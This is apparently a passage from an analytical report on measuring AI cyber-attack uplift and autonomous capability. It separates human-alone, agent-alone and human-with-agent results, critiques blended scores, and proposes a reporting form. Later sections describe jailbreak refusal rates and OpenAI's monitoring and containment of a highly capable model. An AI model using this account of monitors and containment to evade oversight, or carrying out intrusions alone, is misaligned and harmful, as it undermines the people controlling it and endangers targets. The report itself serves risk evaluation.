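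Subtracting H from A makes no sense if the two figures come from different tasks. An agent that starts with a foothold in a network has an easier job than a person who starts outside it, and an agent with two days has an advantage over a person with eight hours. The best way to avoid such mismatches is to run the agent on the targets from the human trial, with the same model, budget and safeguards. RAND's follow-up was cheap to run, so evaluators who already have a safe test environment save very little by omitting the agent-alone condition.

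### Estimating the missing figures from benchmarks

Evaluators who have only benchmark scores can ask experts what those scores imply for real attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading cyber power. Each of their nine risk models multiplies four factors:

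yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers followed the steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first estimated the factors in their risk model for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They then chose two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

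For each factor, experts estimated what its new value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After discussing one another's reasoning, they estimated again. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

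The benchmark score measures the agent working alone, so the experts had to judge how ability on a test would translate into T in a real attack. They also estimated changes that success rates don't measure, such as more criminal groups or more attacks by each group.

#### The ransomware model

Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

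The baseline has 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Each attempt must get through nine steps. For example, the attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running their code and a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attempt costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

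To estimate harm with AI at scale, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The published figures for this ransomware model come from those simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
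| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Yearly harm | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $102 million baseline and the $103 million figure are calculated differently, so the small gap between them does not show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline is a product of single best guesses, while the later figure is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution whose average is much higher. Yearly harm is also very uncertain. With the AI of late 2025, its 95th percentile is about 200 times its 5th.

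The simulated experts were probably too cautious as well, if the human experts are a fair guide. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in places by more than a factor of ten. No one has observed the real values, so it is unknown which set of estimates is closer to the truth.

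#### Results across the nine models

With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which would violate the assumption that T is at least H. But a skilled attacker could stop using a tool that hindered him. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values. The two results are therefore poor evidence that AI weakens such attackers.

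The link between benchmark and attack is weak for some factors. For instance, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench, partly because its cryptography challenges might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. They also left out improvements in defence and assumed attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities.

The models are also out of date. They treat a score of 55% on Cybench as the state of the art, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated. Two new AI systems that both solve nearly every Cybench task would get nearly the same estimates for any factor tied to the benchmark, even if one were much more dangerous.

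Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They still defend estimating, because nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers and a trial can test only models that already exist. Those are good reasons to estimate misuse risk when it can't be measured. But the estimates don't help with an autonomous-operation threshold, because they never separate out what the AI would achieve without its operator.

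### The harmonised-threshold proposal

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check at every company. Their estimate of cyber uplift uses the result of testing an agent alone more directly. They start by estimating that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), and divide that among ten types of attack. For each type, they assume how many extra attacks AI would cause and how often those attacks would succeed.

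For ransomware attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. The researchers assume that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. They also assume that 60% of those added attempts would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

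This calculation treats A as if it were T. A human operator might raise the success rate, while defenders, which real companies have and The Last Ones lacks, might lower it. Nobody has measured either effect. The calculation also counts only the extra attempts, so it omits any improvement in the success rate of existing ones, which T minus H measures. If the existing 50,000 attempts succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, they would add another $20 billion.

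Across all ten types of attack, the estimate is $67.9 billion a year. Only $18 billion of this, from ransomware and data theft at large companies, depends on the range result, so the estimate would still be about $50 billion if the model had never completed the range. Most of that $50 billion comes from phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware at small firms, where the researchers assumed both the extra volume and the success rates.

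Anterola and colleagues present their figures as illustrations but make one strong claim, that releasing such a model to the public would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They argue that this holds even if better defences cancel out all the extra phishing and other high-volume crime, because about $18 billion would remain. But that remainder is also sensitive to their assumptions. If the model added 1% more attempts instead of 10%, and 30% of them succeeded instead of 60%, the remainder would fall to $0.9 billion, below the $1 billion they claim.

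#### Two success rates that differ sevenfold

The researchers also calculated the chance of completing a full attack on a large company by multiplying the chances of its individual steps. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the range. They describe both figures as estimates of the same quantity and do not resolve the difference.

Much of the apparent conflict between the 8.4% and 60% figures disappears once H and A are kept apart. The step probabilities behind the 8.4% come from the ransomware baseline of Murray and colleagues, which describes criminals attacking real companies with negligible help from AI. The 8.4% is therefore closer to a field estimate of H, while the 60% measures A on a simulated network without defenders. Subtracting 8.4% from 60% would give an apparent uplift of about 52 points, but the figures differ in their targets as well as in who carried out the attack.

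#### The proposed trigger

Under the lowest of the proposed thresholds, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed test setup. This threshold doesn't depend on any of the dollar estimates. Outside evaluators could apply the same test to every company, which they can't do with words like "meaningful" or "material".

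Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. This doesn't work, because any success puts the lower end above zero, and even one completion in ten runs puts it at about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would fix the problem, because a model would then need three completions in ten.

The trigger is a threshold on A, so a model that never completes the range wouldn't meet it, even if the model could give people a great deal of help. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the range in ten runs but got through an average of 16 of the 32 steps. A person able to do the remaining steps might have finished the attack much faster with the model than without it, and a less skilled person might have finished only with its help. The proposal makes sense as a minimum trigger, which is how the researchers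 describe it, but evaluators couldn't use a score of zero to rule out misuse risk.

### The objection that benchmarks miss real-world risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's ability is only one part of the risk. Attackers must also find the model worth using, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to operate and helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

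Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. A separate count of phishing fell sharply after a provider of free web domains shut down, which suggests that attackers were short of infrastructure rather than well-written emails. They accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

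The phishing record from 2023 and 2024 raises doubts about both sets of estimates. Of the nine models Murray and colleagues built, the phishing model shows the largest increase in harm from the AI of late 2025. Anterola and colleagues also attribute more of the added harm, $19.2 billion, to phishing and account takeover than to any other type of attack. Because the phishing record is older than these estimates, it doesn't show that they are wrong, but it does show that experts can have a plausible account of how AI would help attackers and still misjudge how much crime follows.

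Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 requests an attacker might make during an intrusion. The models complied at least 90% of the time, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because a chatbot that answered questions didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks or criminals attack at much greater scale. They warned that automated tools could change this. Their argument still applies, but the moderate rating is out of date because agents have since completed whole attacks on test networks.

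They discuss the opposing view that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing serves as an early warning even if most of the abilities it detects never cause harm. They reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities.

How much the objection matters depends on the threshold. An absolute autonomous-operation threshold concerns what a system can do, so a model can cross it even if no criminal ever uses the model. The test still has to resemble the attack the threshold describes, but evaluators don't need to forecast adoption. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, so evaluators do need to forecast adoption, and the objection applies in full. They can't avoid making some estimate, even if it has a 200-fold range.

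For a threshold based on T minus H, evaluators should first check the lower bound, A minus H. If it already exceeds the threshold, they don't need to estimate T. If it doesn't, expert estimates can help them decide which attackers and tasks to include in a human trial. A low estimate can't replace the trial, because an agent that usually fails alone may still succeed with a little human help.

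## How a single blended figure misstates either risk

Evaluators can calculate the lower bound on misuse uplift, A minus H, only if they keep the results for A and H separate. A company that wants one cyber score for each model may instead combine them into a blended figure, which pools or averages results from different conditions, operators or baselines. Two models can then get the same score even though one is far more dangerous.

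### Two models with the same score

Adviser and Raider are two invented models. People who use either one succeed in 60% of their attempts.

| Quantity | Adviser | Raider |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40% | 0% |
| A | 0% | 40% |
| T | 60% | 60% |
| Misuse uplift (T minus H) | 20 points | 60 points |
| Operator's contribution (T minus A) | 60 points | 20 points |
| Average of the two differences | 40 points | 40 points |
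| All AI runs pooled, minus H | −10 points | 50 points |

H doesn't depend on the model, so it differs here only because the two trials used different tasks or different people, which could easily happen if two companies each tested their own model. Adviser never succeeds alone, and the people who used it were already fairly good at the task. Raider raises people's success rate from zero to 60%, and it also carries out the attack by itself in 40% of runs. The average of the two differences is still 40 points for both models.

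The 40-point average overstates both risks for Adviser and understates both for Raider. Adviser's misuse uplift is 20 points and its operator contributes 60, so the average overstates the uplift and makes the model look less dependent on a person than it is. Raider's misuse uplift is 60 points and its operator contributes 20, so the average understates the uplift and makes the model look more dependent than it is. An evaluator using the average would wrongly clear Raider if the misuse threshold were 50 points and wrongly flag Adviser if it were 30.

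The average equals T minus the midpoint of H and A, so it differs from the true misuse uplift by half the gap between H and A. It is too high when unaided people do better than the agent, and too low when the agent does better. As agents improve, they will outperform unaided people more often, and the average will increasingly make models look safer than they are.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If misuse uplift counts for three quarters of the score and the operator's contribution for one quarter, Adviser gets 30 points and Raider gets 50. But a third model with an H of 20% and both A and T at 60% would get the same 30 points as Adviser, even though it succeeds alone in 60% of runs and Adviser never succeeds alone.

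The two comparisons can also point in opposite directions. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues separately reported a gain of 0.53 for people combined with AI over people alone, and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of human or AI alone. Averaging the two gives 0.09, which would suggest that combining people with AI makes hardly any difference.

### Pooling every run that involved AI

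Sorting results only by whether AI took part puts the agent-alone runs and the human-and-agent runs in one group. With equal numbers of each, the pooled success rate is 30% for Adviser and 50% for Raider. Subtracting H gives −10 points for Adviser and 50 points for Raider. This makes Adviser seem to make attackers worse, although people who used it gained 20 points, and it understates Raider's uplift by 10 points.

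Pooling this way understates misuse uplift whenever people with the agent do better than the agent alone. The size of the error depends on how many runs of each kind the evaluators did. Agent-alone runs are usually cheaper, so there may be many more of them. With 90 agent-alone runs and 10 human-and-agent runs, Adviser's figure falls to −34 points and Raider's to 42, although neither model has changed.

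The pooled rate errs in the other direction for autonomy, where it overstates what a system can do alone. Adviser's pooled success rate of 30% would meet a 25% threshold for autonomous operation even though all its successes needed a person. Pooling doesn't distort the result if the people only typed in the goal and then left the agent alone, because those runs are the same as agent-alone runs.

### Mixing operators and baselines

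An average across operators can hide a large uplift in one group. In the earlier invented example of a better-defended network, the model raised novices' success rate by 2 points and trained users' by 13. The average is 7.5 points, so the model would pass a 10-point threshold even though the uplift for trained users exceeds it. RAND's estimates for its easiest attack chain were 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If Aguirre and colleagues had averaged these with equal weights, the result would have been 11.5 points, which also matches neither group.

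If the mix of operators differs between the two conditions, the blended uplift can be larger than the uplift of every group in the trial. On the original network, novices went from 5% to 50% with the model and trained users from 30% to 65%, gains of 45 and 35 points. If trained users make up 80% of the group with the model but only 20% of the group without it, the overall success rates are 62% with the model and 10% without it, an apparent uplift of 52 points. Random assignment prevents this, apart from chance imbalances, but nothing prevents it in a contest where people decide for themselves whether to bring an AI system.

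Baselines can get mixed up because people use "uplift" for any improvement. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns how much a model adds to what a moderately skilled person can do with other tools. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a "7.5% performance uplift over its predecessors" on the Cybench hacking challenges, with Nova 1.0 Pro as the comparison. This figure compares two models' scores on an automated test, with no unaided person as a baseline, so it doesn't measure how much the model would help anyone. Most of the strong improvement was on easy and very easy challenges. Amazon also had expert red teams (people who attack a system to test it) assess the model.

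An evaluator who averages a new model's uplift over its predecessor with its uplift over no AI gets a number with no clear meaning. If novices succeed 5% of the time unaided, 42% with last year's model and 50% with the new one, the new model's uplift is 45 points over no AI and 8 points over its predecessor. The average, 26.5 points, would be right only for a group of attackers half of whom already had the old model.

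The same mistake would be easy to make with RAND's two studies. Sperisen and colleagues compared newer agents with the people in the first trial, half of whom had used chatbots from 2025. Treating all 157 participants as one human baseline would mix unaided people with people who had earlier AI. This would hardly matter on the harder attack chains, because nearly everyone failed them. On the easiest chain, it would probably make the newer agents' lead over unaided people look too small.

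### NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid, the Hack The Box contest, has produced several single figures that readers could mistake for a measure of misuse or autonomy risk. It ran for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges across nine areas of security. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 1,337 human-only teams registered and 958 of them attempted at least one challenge, while 156 AI teams registered and 120 attempted at least one. The AI teams connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside tools.

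The size of the AI teams' advantage depends on which figure a reader picks.

| Measure | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 87 of 120 | 441 of 958 | 1.6 |
| Headline solve rate | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Average of the ratios for each challenge, all teams | – | – | 3.2 |
| The same average, top 25% | – | – | 2.84 |
| The same average, top 10% | – | – | 2.3 |
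| The same average, top 5% | – | – | 1.69 |

Hack The Box describes the comparison group for the headline solve rate in three different ways. The cover of its report limits the figure to teams that had completed a challenge, while the executive summary compares AI teams with "human-only teams" in general. A press release gives 16% as the rate for "top human-only teams". A 70% advantage over the best human teams would be much more impressive than the same advantage over all teams that completed a challenge.

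Hack The Box got the 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate on each challenge and averaging the results. This stops the most popular challenges from dominating the figure, but gives large ratios more influence than small ones. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and those rates are reversed on another, both sides have an average solve rate of 30%, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 in the AI teams' favour.

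The 3.2 ratio also combines very different kinds of work. The ratio ranged from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, whose name suggests defence more than attack. By difficulty, it rose from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. AI teams failed three challenges entirely. Someone judging a threshold for network intrusion would need the results for the relevant challenges rather than an average over all nine areas.

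#### Why it supports no claim about autonomy

NeuroGrid had no group of agents working alone. Hack The Box describes its AI entrants as "human-in-the-loop AI teams", so their results are closest to T. These teams could have produced the same scoreboard whether their agents could do all of the work alone or none of it.

Some entrants nevertheless describe the event as a test of autonomy. CAI, an agent framework from the company Alias Robotics, won with 41 of 45 flags. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) calls the contest "the ultimate test of autonomous hacking capabilities". But the paper also describes CAI as working through competitions automatically with humans "teleoperating", so the winning score alone doesn't show how much the people contributed.

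A detailed account from the fifth-placed entrant shows how one score can mix conditions. The developer 0ca built an agent called BoxPwnr and calls NeuroGrid an AI-only contest in which agents competed autonomously. According to 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, the entry captured 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention". The same write-up lists 30 solved challenges, which 0ca's agents solved in different ways:

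- BoxPwnr solved 18 in automated runs.
- Five came from interactive work in a code editor, under the heading "Human-in-the-Loop".
- Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved seven, one of them only in part. When these agents gave up, 0ca encouraged them to try new approaches.

Counting only the automated runs, the agent solved 18 of 36 challenges, or 50%. Adding the seven solved with Claude Code and Codex raises the rate to 69%, and adding the interactive work raises it to 83%. Whether the seven count toward A depends on what 0ca typed. A script could send a fixed message telling the agent to continue, but a suggestion based on what had gone wrong would count as human help. Even the 50% may understate A, because 0ca used the interactive sessions for challenges that earlier runs hadn't solved, and another automated run might have solved some of them.

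In the winner's account, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also seem to confuse two baselines. Their results show that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that 0ca needed more than 24 hours. In their discussion, they attribute the 24 hours to "human teams" and present CAI as about 20 times faster than people. But 0ca had entered an AI agent, so the 20-fold figure appears to compare two AI entrants.

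An agent-alone group would have shown what the operators contributed. In the university contest, Tang and colleagues first had a proprietary agent attempt all 17 challenges by itself, and it solved 12. With occasional help from its developers, it then solved two of the remaining five, raising the success rate from 71% to 82%. In one of these two, the agent had kept trying to run a program that needed a display, which its environment didn't have. A person told it to analyse the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect more of the code.

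The 12-point gain is only a rough estimate of T minus A. Some of it might have come just from giving the agent another attempt at the challenges it had failed. The helpers were also the agent's own developers, who knew its weaknesses better than most attackers would. But unlike NeuroGrid's rankings, the comparison does separate what the agent did by itself from what it did with help.

Without that separation, Hack The Box's conclusion that "human-AI hybrid models win" goes further than its data. The contest compared hybrid teams only with human-only teams, so it can't show that hybrid teams would have beaten agents working alone. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes an event from earlier that year that set autonomous agent teams against human teams on 20 challenges. Five of the eight agent teams solved 19. If that description is accurate, the event provided evidence about A and H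 but not T. Averaging its results with NeuroGrid's would produce another blended figure.

#### Why the misuse claim is weak

NeuroGrid compares something like T with something like H on the same challenges in the same period. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have been stronger to begin with, although Help Net Security calls NeuroGrid's result a "controlled dataset" and Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison.

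Hack The Box's next large event, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, gives some reason to suspect this. There, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Agents held 2.7% of the registered accounts but submitted 4.2% of the flags. Either the agents helped those teams reach the top or strong teams were more likely to bring agents, and the rankings don't show which. Hack The Box presents the figures as showing that AI appears most often alongside strong practitioners, not that AI made them strong.

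If stronger teams were also more likely to bring AI to NeuroGrid, the contest overstates uplift. It could instead understate uplift, because some entrants may have been better at building agents than at hacking. There is no way to tell which without a measure of each team's ability before the contest.

The fall from 3.2 to 1.69 is also weaker evidence about skill than it seems. Hack The Box chose its "elite" group by teams' rank in the contest, not by their members' prior skill, so a mediocre hacker with an excellent agent could count as elite. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side, the 1.69 compares about six AI teams with about 48 human ones. The ratio would tend to shrink near the top anyway, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges.

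Comparing only the best team from each side is even less informative. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so that side had many more chances to include an exceptional one.

The speed figures are no more reliable. Hack The Box compared median solve times and found AI teams 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security reports that AI teams overall were slightly slower on average. A few very slow solves could explain the difference, since they raise an average much more than a median. Both measures leave out teams that failed.

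Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and in the same report it recommends that companies train their staff in security fundamentals and in directing AI agents. Its finding that AI brings large gains but still needs skilled people suits that business, which is a reason to trust the report's counts more than its interpretation of them. For a misuse judgment, an evaluator can conclude from NeuroGrid only that teams with AI did considerably better than teams without it, and that some of the difference may be due to the AI.

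### The case for one number

A single figure is useful because people can follow it from one model to the next, and a board that has to approve a release can compare it with a limit. A formula fixed in advance may also stop a developer from emphasising whichever test result looks best.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives practical reasons for combining results. Its Capabilities Index draws on about 40 benchmarks to give each model one score. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a combined index can track progress for longer than a single benchmark, which stops being useful once models score close to 100% on it. The method also takes few resources because it uses existing data, and Epoch AI finds that it ranks models plausibly.

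The index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark from the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the same approach, acknowledges that one number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, but uses one mainly for simplicity.

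Blending benchmarks into one figure loses relatively little information about general capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68.

Misuse uplift and the operator's contribution don't keep rising together. In the invented figures below, a model improves over three versions while H stays at 5%.

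| Version | A | T | T minus H | T minus A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 45 points | 40 points | 42.5 points |
| Late | 75% | 80% | 75 points | 5 points | 40 points |

At first both differences grow, because the model becomes useful to people before it can work alone. Then the agent catches up with its operator, and the operator contributes less. Between the middle and late versions the average falls slightly, even though misuse uplift rises by 30 points and the agent's own success rate rises from 10% to 75%. Anyone tracking only the average would think the danger had stopped growing.

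Economists have had a similar argument about composite indices, which combine several statistics about a country into one score. The OECD repeats the view that these indices are much easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but says that users often misread them because it isn't clear how they were made. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (2022) lists simplistic policy conclusions among the drawbacks of using an index without the indicators behind it. A blended cyber score carries less risk if its components appear beside it and nobody uses it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

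An average does not always mislead. If novices, trained users and experts all gain more than the threshold requires, any average of their gains will exceed it too, provided that the mix of operators is the same with and without the model. An average can also be the right measure when a threshold concerns total expected harm. Evaluators should then weight each group by the number of attacks it is likely to make and the damage each attack would do, not by the number of volunteers they recruited from it.

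A board can also make a single decision without combining the two measures into one score. It could require stronger safeguards if misuse uplift reaches 50 points or if the agent alone succeeds in 30% of runs. Raider would meet both conditions and Adviser would meet neither. The board would also know whether to guard against criminals using the model, the model operating alone, or both.

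## Reporting results so that both judgments can be checked

A board can set separate limits for misuse and autonomous operation, but it can apply them only if evaluators report the results each limit depends on. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. One complained that model cards, the documents developers publish about new models, often make it very hard to tell what a study involved, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise.

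### The minimum report

The form below covers one task. Evaluators fill in a new copy for each task and keep the two conclusions apart.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task | The target, its defences, the starting position and what counts as success |
| H, A and T | Successes and attempts in each condition on this task, with 95% intervals |
| Operators | A separate row for each skill level, with participants' experience of AI |
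| Model | Exact version and interface, and any change during the test |
| Budget | Time, tokens and money per attempt, for people and for agents |
| Safeguards | On, off or bypassed, with the number of refusals |
| Human help | What the rules allowed in agent-alone runs, and every intervention |
| Baseline | The tools the human-alone group had, and the dates of the test |
| Misuse conclusion | The threshold, T minus H or its lower bound, and the attackers it covers |
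| Autonomous-operation conclusion | The threshold, A, and the kind of target it covers |

A reader can recalculate any difference or interval from the number of people in each group and the number who succeeded. These counts matter most when a result is zero, because even if none of 40 people succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

The levels of H and T matter because a ratio alone is easy to misread. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

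A model's name doesn't identify its version. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cyber study with models that could run code and install tools. The models later began to refuse more often, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If that happens halfway through a three-month trial, T reflects a mixture of two systems.

The record of human help should include any hints in the instructions. SC Media describes a test in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour but failed to find the cause of a suspicious event on a cloud server. A human analyst found an exposed management page with default login details in about five minutes. The agent might have succeeded if someone had told it where to look. Without a record of that hint, readers would credit the agent with the analyst's contribution.

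### Two published reports compared

No developer appears to have published a cyber system card that gives H, A and T on the same tasks. The closest example is a biology study by Zhang and colleagues. On a test of human pathogen knowledge, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with language models. The models alone averaged 41.1%, and experts without AI scored 31.0%. Misuse uplift was therefore about 31 points, and the operator's contribution was close to zero.

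On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%, so T minus A was about −24 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8%. That is 17 points above the average model but only 7 above the best one, so a report needs to specify which model's score it used as A. The conditions also differed. The models answered these questions without the long interactions that participants had, and experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Readers can allow for those differences because the study reports each group separately.

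*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gives much less information on cyber. It compares the model's solve rate on 40 capture-the-flag challenges with that of its predecessor, Nova Pro. Amazon's security teams also tried to develop malware and find zero-days with the model. But the paper gives no cyber figure for humans working alone, which Amazon's threshold requires because it is comparative.

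The challenge results also reflect both the model's ability and its safeguards. In one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it produced a working exploit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that in others it held back because of its safety training. An attacker who bypassed those safeguards might have seen a higher success rate. The overall verdict that Nova Premier is safe for public release may well be right, but readers can't use these results to check it against the uplift threshold.

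OpenAI gave no human-alone figure in its September statement on Astra's Critical rating either. This matters less, because the Critical threshold is absolute.

### RAND's results in the form

The entries below come from RAND's public summaries of its human trial and agent follow-up. "Empty" means the summaries give no figure, and anyone making a formal judgment should look for it in the full studies.

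| Task and operator | H | T | T minus H | A | T minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest chain, novices | Empty | Empty | 18 points; interval empty | Solved; rate empty | Not comparable |
| Easiest chain, technical participants | Empty | Empty | 5 points; interval empty | Solved; rate empty | Not comparable |
| Harder chains, both groups | Near zero; counts empty | Near zero; counts empty | Near zero; interval empty | Solved; rate empty | Not comparable |

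| Condition | Human trial | Agent follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Capabilities as of April 2026 |
| Model | Five chatbots; results for each one empty | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Budget | Eight hours; tokens and money empty | Under an hour per challenge, under $20 in total |
| Safeguards | On; half of the AI group met refusals | Public models; refusals empty |
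| Human help | Participants did the work with a chatbot's advice | Simple prompts and help with hung processes; number of interventions empty |
| Number of attempts | 157 people; number in each skill group empty | Empty |
| Baseline tools | No AI; other tools empty | Same H as the human trial |

T and A are not comparable because T comes from people using 2025 chatbots and A comes from newer models running as agents. On the harder chains, T minus A would be a large negative number, which would look as if people had made the agent perform worse, even though they never used that agent.

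A minus H is more useful. The targets were the same, and the agent took less time than the people had, so extra time can't explain its lead. At least one result needs checking, though, because in that case a model built on an earlier model's progress.

On misuse, the trial neither establishes nor rules out a substantial uplift for attackers below expert level using 2025 chatbots with safeguards on. For a novice who can install Claude Code with the 2026 models, uplift on the harder chains is probably large, because hardly anyone completed them unaided and the agent solved them all. Its size remains unknown without the number of runs.

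The conclusion about autonomous operation is narrower. Claude Code can complete attacks of this kind on undefended targets with almost no human help, but Sperisen and colleagues give no success rate, and a strict evaluator would need to repeat the runs with automatic restarts. The results provide little evidence about whether Claude Code would meet a threshold that involves hardened targets, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

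### What each conclusion should change

A misuse finding concerns the people who use a model, so it should affect who gets access, which requests the model refuses and how closely the company monitors accounts. A finding of autonomous operation also applies inside the company, including during training, when there are no customers or accounts to restrict. This finding should affect how the model is contained, which tools and networks it may use, and who can monitor and stop it.

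OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 shows the difference. Within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced isolated test environments and tighter limits on network and tool access. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

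Eleven days later, OpenAI added that it now required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It had designed its network controls so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, but extended it to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.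 The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These measures would do little to stop a criminal with a customer account. On 1 September, OpenAI described other safeguards for that risk, including stricter refusals for accounts it considered higher-risk and limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

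Evaluators should record T both with and without such safeguards. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate is the share of requests refused, not the share of attackers stopped, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time.

When A is high, both sets of safeguards are usually needed, because a novice can start the agent too. When A is low and misuse uplift is high, controls on users should come first. Developers also train models to stay within their authorised scope, but H, A and T don't measure how often a model oversteps, so the report should present evidence about that separately.

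### Combining several kinds of evidence

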